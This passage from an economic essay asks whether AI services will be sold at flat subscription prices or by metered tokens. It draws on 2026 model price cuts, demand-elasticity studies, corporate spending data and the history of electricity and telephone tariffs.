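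The last source of cheaper computing is keeping machines busier. OpenAI does this by spreading requests across its data centres and chips according to load, the length of the text and what each machine has in its cache. Background requests can also fill quiet hours, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, offers 30 per cent off its newest models for eligible requests that can wait two hours and 40 per cent off for those that can wait eight.

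### OpenAI cuts the price of Luna by 80 per cent

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut Terra's prices by 20 per cent, to $2 and $12, and left Sol's at $5 and $30.

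OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency gains. It reports that Sol rewrote much of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. OpenAI adds that better load balancing "dramatically reduced" its costs, but gives no figure.

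If both published gains applied in full to Luna, its cost would fall by only about 30 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), far less than the 80 per cent price cut. The rest of the cut must have come from gains that OpenAI didn't quantify, a smaller margin, or a launch price that had been well above cost. Efficiency alone also doesn't easily explain why the price of Sol stayed the same.

Competition explains some of this. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and from customers who had become more interested in price. Before the cut, Luna cost the same per input token as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and afterwards it cost a fifth as much. It also became cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost $0.25 and $1.50, and Willison moved one of his sites from the Google model to Luna that day. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) dates the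 next cut to 22 September, when GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember followed in October and November at the same price. Three companies are unlikely to have identical costs, so they were presumably matching one another's prices.

Which of these explanations is right may not matter to the flat-price argument, as long as the price keeps falling. Subscribers also benefited, because OpenAI left subscription fees and usage allowances unchanged but counted each Luna request as fewer credits. An allowance that covers several times as much use is closer to unlimited, and a subscriber who never reaches the limit is in effect paying a flat rate.

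### Prices at the top of the range

The most capable models have become cheaper too, but more slowly.

| Model and predecessor | Earlier price, input/output per million tokens | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, after GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, after Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, after GPT-5.6 Terra at launch | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $5 |
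| GPT-6 Luna, after GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, after Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The price of cached input fell further. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $1 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20. Google, however, launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 and $10 and scheduled both prices to double on 1 December 2026.

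Du found the same split in the older data. The price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, though the fit is loose, and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. The price of any given ability falls faster than this, because the models in each tier keep improving. OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year before, at roughly 6 per cent of their cost per task. A customer whose needs don't change can therefore expect to pay almost nothing within a few years. In *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, Miessler expects the market to split into expensive frontier models for the few who need them and very cheap models for nearly everything else.

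### How much one person can read

To charge a flat price, a seller needs to know what the average subscriber will cost, but it doesn't need tokens to be free. When people read what the model writes, their reading speed limits that cost.

Someone who reads ten tokens a second, a brisk pace, for eight hours on each of 22 working days gets through 6.3 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost $3.17 at GPT-6 Luna's output price and $253 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. Someone who reads for 20 minutes every day gets through 360,000 tokens a month, which would cost 18 cents on Luna and $14.40 on Astra. Prompts and reasoning tokens would add to these costs, but on Luna even the full-time reader could fit within a $20 subscription.

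The average cost per subscriber becomes more predictable as the number of subscribers grows. If the monthly cost per subscriber varies with a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* independent subscribers varies with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Suppose subscribers cost $4 each on average, with a standard deviation of $10. With 100 subscribers, the average could easily be $3 or $5 in a given month. With 10,000, it will almost certainly be between $3.70 and $4.30, so the seller can set a fee with confidence without knowing what any one subscriber will do. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's bundle relies on the same principle, applied to valuations instead of costs.

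OpenAI doesn't seem to have reasoned this way when it chose its flat price. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company tested $20 and $42 and that people thought $42 was a little too much (Fortune, 2025).

Pooling customers protects a seller against chance differences in how much they use. It doesn't help when everyone's use rises together, for example because a new feature runs agents in the background, or when the plan attracts mostly heavy users. By January 2025, OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its expensive plan with higher usage limits, and Altman was considering charging by use.

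### "Too cheap to meter"

OpenAI's announcement of the July cut quoted Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, calling Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home.

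Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that Strauss meant fusion, on which the commission was then working in secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When radio reporters asked Strauss a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the prediction and compared electricity to water.

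Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion, and said that utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one". More than 70 years later, most households still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. Even when fuel is cheap, the companies have to pay for enough power stations and wires to meet demand at the busiest hour. An AI provider whose chips are all busy is in a similar position.

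Altman used Strauss's phrase at an infrastructure conference in March 2026, acknowledging that it "didn't quite work" for energy, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reports that in the same speech he predicted people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter". The two statements are compatible if he meant only that the price per unit would be very low, but in that case the phrase does not support flat prices.

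Whether capacity is growing faster than demand is a better test for flat pricing than the price of a unit. Odlyzko (2014) offers this test in *Will Smart Pricing Finally Take Off?*. On wired networks capacity was growing faster, so companies needed to fill their lines, and flat rates encouraged use. On wireless networks demand could exceed what the technology could carry, and Odlyzko expected some charging by use to survive there. AI in 2026 looks more like wireless. The day before it cut the price of Luna, OpenAI wrote of "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity".

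Odlyzko also observes that simple prices serve consumers best for small, frequent purchases, while complex pricing suits large, rare ones. A chat message is a small purchase, and an agent's all-day programming job can be a large one. GitHub already prices its products this way, with unlimited code completions and metered agents.

### Agents and dearer models

The main objection to the flat-price case is that only people are limited by how fast they can read. Willison's longest session on the day Fable 5 came out used 55.9 million tokens and cost $74, more than three months of a $20 subscription. At ten tokens a second, a person would need 65 days of nonstop reading to get through that much. Very little of it was new text, though. All his agents together produced about 300,000 tokens that day, which a person could read in a little over eight hours. Almost everything else was the model rereading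 its own history at each step.

The price of those repeated tokens has also fallen fastest. They cost Willison about $58 in June, and would cost less than $12 at Fable 5.2's cached rate. Defenders of flat prices can fairly say that this problem is shrinking. But nothing limits how many agents a customer runs at once, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 coordinating more than a thousand subagents on one piece of work. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) also notes that uneven use pushes companies that charge the same price for every seat towards limits. Of the seven companies whose pricing it could track at all four dates between 2023 and 2026, only Gamma, which makes presentation software, changed its basic scheme, moving from a flat seat price to a subscription with a usage quota. The sample is small, but none of the seven moved towards a flat price.

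Customers also move to better models as they appear, so the price they pay falls more slowly than the price of any one model. In July 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30. By November it was GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, even after a cut of 20 per cent. The fastest version of Astra costs three times the standard rate, and from March 2027 it will cost six times that rate. The programmer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, wrote that before Fable, a new model would arrive at the same price or cheaper and fix most of a programmer's problems. With Fable, he and his colleagues had to think about which work deserved the expensive model. Whether total bills rise or fall depends on how much more people use the models.

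Still, competition can force a seller to offer a flat price it would rather avoid. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and sell it only by the token, because it was short of computing capacity. Then OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its own subscribers and temporarily lifted one of their usage limits. Anthropic postponed the change and then dropped it. From 20 July, the Max plans ($100 and $200 a month) and the Team Premium plan permanently included Fable 5, though subscribers could spend only half of their usage limits on it. People on Anthropic's $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for Fable 5 by use. Willison estimated in June that he was getting about $1,000 of use a month from each company for $100.

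## Whether cheaper tokens mean smaller bills

A customer's AI bill is the price per token, times the tokens used per task, times the number of tasks. The argument for flat prices depends on tokens per task and the number of tasks growing slowly enough that the bill falls along with the price, while the argument for metering depends on them growing too fast for that.

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer 10,000 customer emails a month. Each takes 2,000 tokens at $5 per million, so the month costs $100. Then the price falls by 80 per cent, to $1 per million. The shop lets the model look up each customer's past orders before replying, which raises the tokens per message to 8,000, and also has it answer 5,000 web chats a month. It now uses 120 million tokens a month instead of 20 million and pays $120. The shop presumably thinks the extra service is worth the larger bill. But a software company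 that had sold it unlimited replies for $110 a month, and paid for the tokens itself, would have turned a $10 monthly profit into a $10 loss.

### How much use has to grow

Price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, customers buy a quantity *Q* = *k* × *p*^(−ε), where *p* is the price and *k* depends on the size of the market. Spending is price times quantity, or *k* × *p*^(1−ε), and *k* cancels when the new spending is divided by the old:

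new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)

An 80 per cent cut leaves the price at 0.2 times its old level. If the elasticity is 1.1, spending is multiplied by 0.2^(−0.1), or about 1.17, a rise of 17 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.8, spending is multiplied by 0.2^0.2 and falls by about 27 per cent. If it is exactly 1, use rises fivefold and spending stays the same. The shop's sixfold rise in use corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.11.

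The constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption. Most estimates come from price differences much smaller than 80 per cent, and people may respond differently to a cut that deep. Usage could grow more than the estimates imply if the lower price leads to uses nobody had considered, or less if customers already use as much as they want.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that James Watt's steam engine, which needed less coal to do the same work, had not reduced England's use of coal. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the engine made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it, and consumption rose sharply. Economists call it a Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

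For AI, the resource is chip time or the electricity that powers the chips. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way the paradox could arise. People don't run jobs that cost more than they are worth, so a price cut adds the jobs that were just short of worthwhile. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that cheaper tokens lengthen the jobs people already give to models, because customers want more reasoning and checking in each answer. It uses this to argue against the idea that intelligence will become too cheap to meter.

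Demirer and colleagues formalize the condition by assuming that competition keeps the price of a token equal to *c*, the cost of producing it. Total spending is then *c* × *D*(*c*), where *D*(*c*) is the number of tokens customers want at that price. Spending rises as *c* falls only if the elasticity of demand is greater than one. In that case chip use rises too, because customers' money pays only for chip time.

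When a seller cuts its price by accepting a thinner margin, customers' bills can fall while chip use rises. Suppose the price halves with no gain in efficiency, and use rises by 50 per cent. Customers spend 25 per cent less, but the seller needs 50 per cent more chip time. Some of OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut to Luna may have come from a thinner margin, since the efficiency gains it published don't account for all of the cut. Because the extra use makes chips scarcer, a seller that is short of them has a reason to keep charging by usage.

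### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues took most of their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models from many companies over one connection. They also had records of how firms used models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025.

Good models tend to be expensive and popular, so comparing the prices of different models with their use is misleading. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared companies that host the same open-weight model. Because the model is identical wherever it runs, price is a likely reason if a cheaper host gets more traffic. They used 32,539 daily observations and accounted for each host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest prompt it accepts.

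Controlling only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08, and comparing them on the same day while adjusting for lasting differences between hosts gave 1.11. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. An 80 per cent price cut would lower spending by 40 per cent at the low end of that interval and more than double it at the high end.

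Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. The estimate includes developers who switch to a cheaper host of the same model without using any more AI. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts partly by price unless customers choose their own, so some of the measured response is automatic. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity of the whole market, but they expect it to be substantially smaller and conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use the models.

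Demirer and colleagues called these estimates preliminary in their December 2025 working paper. In 2026 three of the four economists published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, subtitled *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*. Its abstract still includes the finding on falling prices but not the one on elasticity, and the new version uses only OpenRouter data.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used weekly OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. Models rarely change price after launch, so only about 0.02 per cent of the variation in prices came from individual models changing price. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products by company and tier, such as one company's flagships. A group's average price does change, but it also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within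 the group, even if no seller has cut a price.

This gave an elasticity of 0.78, which means that price cuts lower spending, on the assumption that OpenRouter carries half of the relevant market. If it carries two-thirds, the elasticity is 1.10, and price cuts raise spending. Nobody knows the real share. Under both assumptions, Lisk also found that customers are about 15 times as responsive to price changes when switching between two closed products, or two open ones, as when switching between a closed product and an open one.

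*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter of more than 100 trillion tokens, gives the lowest estimate. Across the models on OpenRouter's marketplace, a price 10 per cent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But this compares different models, and cheaper models are often weaker. The 0.55 estimate that Demirer and colleagues set aside has the same flaw.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Spending after an 80% price cut |
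|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11 | +19% |
| Lisk | Company and tier groups, OpenRouter half of the market | 0.78 | −30% |
| Lisk | The same groups, OpenRouter two-thirds of the market | 1.10 | +17% |
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | −78% |

### OpenRouter's summer discounts

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, developers could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July. With both reductions, Terra cost 60 per cent less than at launch for most of the period, and Luna 90 per cent less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, average daily use was 5.6 times its level in the preceding weeks for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, was only 1.1 times its earlier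 level.

At the deeper discounts, customers spent about 38 per cent more on Luna than before and more than twice as much on Terra. Under the spending formula, those increases correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But Sol was equally new and hardly grew, which suggests that the discounts caused most of the growth in the other two.

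Many of the customers were already buying AI from someone else, though. Suppose customers buy 1,000 units of tokens at $1 each, 10 of them from one seller. That seller cuts its price to 20 cents and sells 60 units, of which 40 come from its rivals and 10 are new to the market. Its revenue rises from $10 to $12. From its own accounts, the seller would conclude that the elasticity is 1.11 and that cheaper tokens mean bigger bills. But customers as a whole have bought only 1 per cent more tokens, and their total spending has fallen from $1,000 to $962.

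On OpenRouter, Terra and Luna rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of all tokens. Rival companies lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' share. Because shares add up to 100 per cent, they don't measure how much of the use was new. Most rivals handled slightly more tokens during the discount than before, though Anthropic handled fewer, so some of the demand may have been new. Some of it may have been new only to OpenRouter, because a developer who normally bought directly from OpenAI could save half by buying through the marketplace.

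OpenRouter also followed customers for six days after the discount ended. Of the more than 100,000 who had used the two models during the discount, about 32 per cent still used them, and 18 per cent used them at least as heavily as before. Average daily volume was 38 per cent higher than during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have been unusually large.

They were still paying less than in July, since OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force and Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at launch. But the end of the discount doubled the price of both models overnight, and use went up. Something other than price was increasing it, perhaps developers who had built the models into their products during the discount and were now putting those products into use. That growth makes it hard to say how much of the original jump was due to the lower price.

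### The average price customers pay

Models of a given quality have become much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price OpenRouter customers paid hardly changed in 2025. Before any discount for cached text, input tokens stayed close to $1 per million, and output tokens fluctuated between about $2 and $4.

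Customers were moving to better models as fast as the old ones got cheaper. Demirer and colleagues scored each model with an index of test results, and the median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the blogger asator quotes the paper's journal version, which compares this with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while the machines improved enormously. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi (2026) reads the data as showing that the average price paid rose during 2025, probably because Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May and customers moved to them.

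The pattern changed in 2026, at least among American businesses. The best evidence comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software and publishes research on its customers' spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens, after caching and other discounts, fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Ramp's monthly update for November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), reports a further fall of 21 per cent in a month.

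Price cuts explain only part of this. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that customers were also switching to mid-range models such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, and that some companies had begun setting defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive ones. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent by early September. The choice of model greatly affects the bill. In April, Ramp found that businesses paid an average of 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's small models, and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, then its flagship.

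So the average price depends on what customers buy as well as on what sellers charge. In 2025 customers spent the savings on better models, and in the summer of 2026 some kept the money.

### Tokens per task

*State of AI* found that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average answer from about 150 tokens to 400. A request therefore used nearly four times as many tokens, so the price per token would have had to fall by about three-quarters to keep the cost of a request the same.

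Programming caused most of the growth. Requests to write or repair code often contained more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short. Programming's share of all tokens also rose from about 11 per cent in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would have seen little change in tokens per task.

These counts are per request, and an agent makes many requests to complete a task, as in Willison's 55.9-million-token session. Because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cached text, the cost of a task rises much more slowly than its token count.

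Failed attempts add to the tokens per task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, defines the cost of a completed task as

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. By PitchBook's own formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs 75 per cent as much, though PitchBook argues that it is no cheaper. It does save money unless someone has to spend time finding the failures, which is usually the case. At $60 an hour, a minute spent checking an answer costs $1, which would buy two million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna.

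*The Headless Firm* includes such costs by adding the expected cost of mistakes to the computing cost of each task. The expected cost of mistakes is small for an agent that only drafts text, but it can be much larger than the cost of the tokens for an agent that sends payments or changes a customer's records. Cheaper tokens then make it worthwhile to have the model check its work several times, which raises the number of tokens per task again.

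Agents that ran without people could also multiply the number of tasks, but businesses hardly use them that way yet. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that if agents were working around the clock, businesses would use tokens more evenly through the week. In Ramp's data, token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, as company card spending does, and the weekend share isn't growing. People still start and supervise most of the work, so their working hours limit how much gets done.

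### What companies spend

Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that the average business on Ramp spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year before, even though prices at any given quality were falling fast. This contradicted a forecast, mentioned in the report, that AI spending would level off as the price of tokens went to zero. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its president, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to connect the spending with better features for customers.

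The growth slowed in the summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* argued in August that businesses were reaching their limit, and in the September instalment Ramp doubted that they were buying enough extra tokens to offset the lower prices. Among the 1 per cent of firms that spend most per employee, median monthly spending fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp cautioned that this is a small group, that its figures change as late transactions arrive, and that many engineers take August off.

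The decline didn't last. By October the same measure had reached $10,200, and smaller spenders were also paying more than in the spring. The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* gives Ramp's earlier figures, from its June index.

| Monthly AI spending per employee | June 2026 index | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,500 | $10,200 | +36% |
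| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |

TechInformed describes the data as covering more than 70,000 businesses. The firms in each group can change from month to month, and the spending includes subscriptions, coding agents and rented chips as well as tokens. Even so, bills per employee clearly rose while tokens got much cheaper.

Total AI spending across all firms has been flatter. Kharazian reports that it rose 1.65 per cent in October, to a new peak. Spending on tokens rose 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. If the average price fell by 21 per cent over the same period, businesses must have bought 27 to 29 per cent more tokens, almost exactly offsetting the lower price. That would make the price elasticity of demand slightly more than 1 if use would not have grown at the old price. But use had been growing for other reasons,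 so the effect of price alone was probably smaller.

Some of that growth comes from new kinds of work. Customer-service departments accounted for 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Engineers still accounted for 72 per cent. They were using more tokens, but their spending was below its summer high. Kharazian expects customer service to run mostly on cheap, fast models. If it does, a large rise in tasks might add little to the bill.

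The total also depends heavily on a few customers. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. SemiAnalysis judged earlier in 2026 that the heaviest customers were very unlikely to cut back before the end of the year, and October's figures support that so far. A firm spending $10,200 a month on each employee has a strong reason to monitor its usage, but the median firm spends less per employee than the price of one $20 subscription.

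## Whether customers accept a meter: electricity, telephones, internet access and cloud computing

Customers often refuse to pay by use, even when it would save them money. Economists call this the flat-rate bias, and sellers of telephone calls and internet access have repeatedly failed to overcome it. Yet households have bought electricity by the unit for more than a century, and companies rent computers from Amazon by the second. When Altman compares AI to a utility, he assumes that AI customers will behave like electricity customers, while people who expect flat prices think they will behave like telephone customers.

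### Electricity

Some early electricity companies charged a fixed sum for each lamp, however long it burned, so customers saved nothing by switching it off. Thomas Edison's company used meters in the 1880s, at first glass jars in which the current moved zinc from one metal plate to another. An employee weighed the plates to work out the bill, and customers could not check it themselves until meters with readable dials replaced the jars.

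A meter counts units, but the seller still has to decide what to charge for them. In 1882 Edison matched the price of gas light instead of basing his price on his own costs, according to Faruqui's *The global movement toward cost reflective tariffs* (2017). The English engineer John Hopkinson thought the price should follow the cost, and in *Report from John Hopkinson, September 9th, 1882* he suggested charging customers for their maximum use as well as for the units they consumed. He gave the full argument in an 1892 lecture, which Detroit's electricity company reprinted in *The Development of Scientific Rates for Electricity Supply* (Hopkinson, Greene and colleagues, 1915).

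Hopkinson imagined a power station that could light 40,000 lamps at once, which took 2,500 units an hour (a unit is a kilowatt-hour). Keeping it ready all year while supplying almost no electricity would cost £28,010 for interest, repairs, wages and the coal that kept the boilers hot. Running it at full power day and night would cost £59,250, so readiness would make up nearly half the cost even at full use. Readiness would cost about £11 a year for each unit per hour of capacity, and each unit supplied would add only a third of a penny.

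A customer who drew his maximum load for one hour a day cost the company about 7.7 pence per unit (at 240 pence to the pound), compared with 2.2 pence at four hours a day and 0.65 pence around the clock. No single price per unit could match the cost of serving both a shop that burned its lights all evening and a house that lit its dining room for an hour.

Hopkinson proposed a fixed charge based on each customer's greatest rate of use, plus a metered charge for the units used. The Board of Trade, which regulated suppliers, let some companies he advised charge up to £3 a quarter for each unit per hour of maximum demand, plus twopence for each unit used. This was cheaper than a simple rate of eightpence a unit for anyone who used their maximum for more than 480 hours a year, or about 80 minutes a day. Hopkinson knew that people might object to paying for lamps they hadn't lit, so he proposed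 letting them choose the simple rate instead. He was content for customers who used little to stay with gas.

Arthur Wright refined the scheme by basing the fixed part on the most a customer had actually drawn, and in 1898 the American engineer William Barstow proposed charging by time of day. The savings from steady use gave electricity companies a reason to merge. Large businesses still commonly pay for their peak demand, but most households pay mainly by the unit. Faruqui's list of objections to higher fixed charges includes the difficulty of selling even stable ones. Households accepted a meter for use far more readily than a charge for capacity, although capacity was a large part of the cost.

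Capacity is an even larger part of the cost of AI than it was of Hopkinson's electricity. On the figures given earlier, running an eight-chip server at full load adds only about 5 per cent to the cost of having it, whereas Hopkinson's station cost more than twice as much at full power as on standby. On cost alone, AI companies have a stronger reason than he had to charge for capacity.

Hopkinson's tariff is harder to apply to someone using a chatbot, who takes up a small share of a batch for a few seconds and has no maximum demand worth measuring. The closest equivalent is a limit on use per session, like Copilot's, which restrains people at the busiest times. AI has one advantage over electric light, which is that some of the work can wait, and this is why OpenAI offers discounts on slow requests. Hopkinson distinguished between work that a supplier can schedule, as a cotton mill can, and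 work that it must do the moment the customer asks. Electric light was entirely of the second kind because batteries were so expensive.

### Telephones

American households got used to unlimited local calls for a monthly fee. In 1905, investigators of New York's telephone service called this pricing unjust to small users and financially unsound, as Odlyzko (2000) recounts in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*. Most of the country still kept it for the rest of the century.

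In 1997 Americans, who paid a flat rate for local calls, spent 36.9 minutes a day per person on the telephone, against 12.7 in Britain, where local calls were metered. American telephone companies still earned more relative to the size of the economy, with revenue of 2.86 per cent of national income against 2.51 per cent in Britain. Culture and income could account for some of the difference in calling, but Odlyzko notes that calls per line also fell by about a third when the British Post Office began charging for local calls in 1920, although the fall began before the charges did.

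The Bell System, which ran most American telephones, tested metered service in the 1970s. Customers could usually choose a cheap plan with a few free calls and high charges after that, an intermediate plan, or unlimited calling at a flat rate. Most kept the flat rate, typically including more than 60 per cent of those who made almost no calls and would have saved the most by switching. The trials caused such anger that some states passed laws to stop companies from withdrawing flat rates.

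Odlyzko gives the reasons investigators found for telephone customers preferring a flat rate. The most important, in his view, is that customers wanted insurance against a huge bill, for example if a son came home from college and telephoned his girlfriend all day. They also overestimated how much they used the telephone and disliked having to decide whether each call was worth the money.

Raising usage charges brings in little extra revenue if customers can choose a flat rate instead. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, modelled households that could choose between flat and measured service. Households on measured service did respond to the price of calls, but higher usage charges barely changed the company's revenue, because enough households were already on a flat rate or would switch to one. GitHub avoided this problem in 2026 by replacing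 its old plans with metered ones for new monthly customers.

Estimates of how many customers overpay vary widely. A table of studies compiled by the German association Münchner Kreis includes findings that 65 and 76 per cent of flat-rate customers would have saved money by paying by use. It also includes a finding that only 6 to 12 per cent would have, while 62 to 67 per cent of customers paying by use would have saved with a flat rate.

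The low figures match Eugenio Miravete's work on a 1986 experiment in Kentucky. The local telephone company in Louisville let customers keep unlimited calls for $18.70 a month or switch to a measured plan for $14.02. The measured plan included up to $5 of calls, but customers who went over that paid for all their calls, including the first $5. Compared with the flat rate, a customer with $5 of calls saved $4.68, and one with $5.01 paid 33 cents more. A three-minute daytime call to someone nearby cost 8 cents, so the allowance covered about 62 of them a month.

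*Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?* (Miravete, 2000) found that most people who chose the flat rate were heavy users for whom it was the right choice. About 6 per cent of the sample changed plans within three months, although those on the wrong plan stood to save only about $5 a month. Customers predicted their own use poorly, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the number of calls they expected to make and the number they made. Households in the Bell trials had overestimated their calls, but those in Louisville underestimated theirs by 29 per cent on average, which would make a metered bill higher than they expected.

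Later work on the same data supports him on learning. Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2013), in *Consumer inertia, choice dependence and learning from experience*, also found that mistakes did not last, even though the savings were small. A second analysis, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), found that people on flat plans learned more slowly because only measured customers got itemised bills. The Kentucky results don't reliably show how many people would choose a meter, though. About 10 per cent of Louisville customers took the measured plan, compared with 30 per cent of the sample, probably because the company had picked households likely to want it.

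Customers who pay a little more for a flat rate may do so to avoid worrying about their bills. Miravete rejected ordinary risk aversion as the explanation, and a $5 swing in a telephone bill is too small to matter much to a household's finances. Herweg (2010), in *Uncertain Demand, Consumer Loss Aversion, and Flat-Rate Tariffs*, assumes instead that people dislike any bill higher than they expected, however small the difference.

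In his simplest example, a customer would use 6 units in a quiet month and 10 in a busy one if units were free. Each unit costs the seller *c*. If the price is also *c*, the customer uses *c* fewer units in either month, and his bill is 4*c* higher in a busy month than in a quiet one. Under a flat rate he uses the full 6 or 10, and the use that is worth less than it costs wastes *c*²/2. Let α be the chance of a quiet month, and let a loss weigh λ times as much as an equal gain. The customer would then pay (λ − 1) × α × (1 − α) × 4*c* to avoid the swings, and a flat rate earns more when

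8 × (λ − 1) × α × (1 − α) > *c*

Suppose losses weigh twice as much as gains, and high-use and low-use months are equally likely. If a unit costs $1, a flat rate wastes 50 cents, but the customer would pay $1 to avoid the swings in the bill. If a unit costs $3, the waste is $4.50 and the customer would pay only $3, so a meter is better. Waste rises with the square of the cost, while the value of a steady bill rises only in proportion to it. Herweg therefore expects flat rates for hire cars but not for heating oil, where demand is uncertain but each unit is expensive. If some customers dislike surprises more than others do, the seller does best by offering both kinds of tariff.

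In the model, customers stop at 6 or 10 units even when the next one is free. This assumption fits a person chatting with an AI model but may not fit a company running agents.

### Internet access

In the early 1990s, online services such as America Online (AOL) charged by the hour. According to Odlyzko, the hourly charge annoyed AOL's members more than junk mail or dropped connections did. One member told AOL's head, Steve Case, that the company was cheating her. When he looked up her account and told her that the proposed flat fee of $19.95 a month would cost her more, she said she didn't care.

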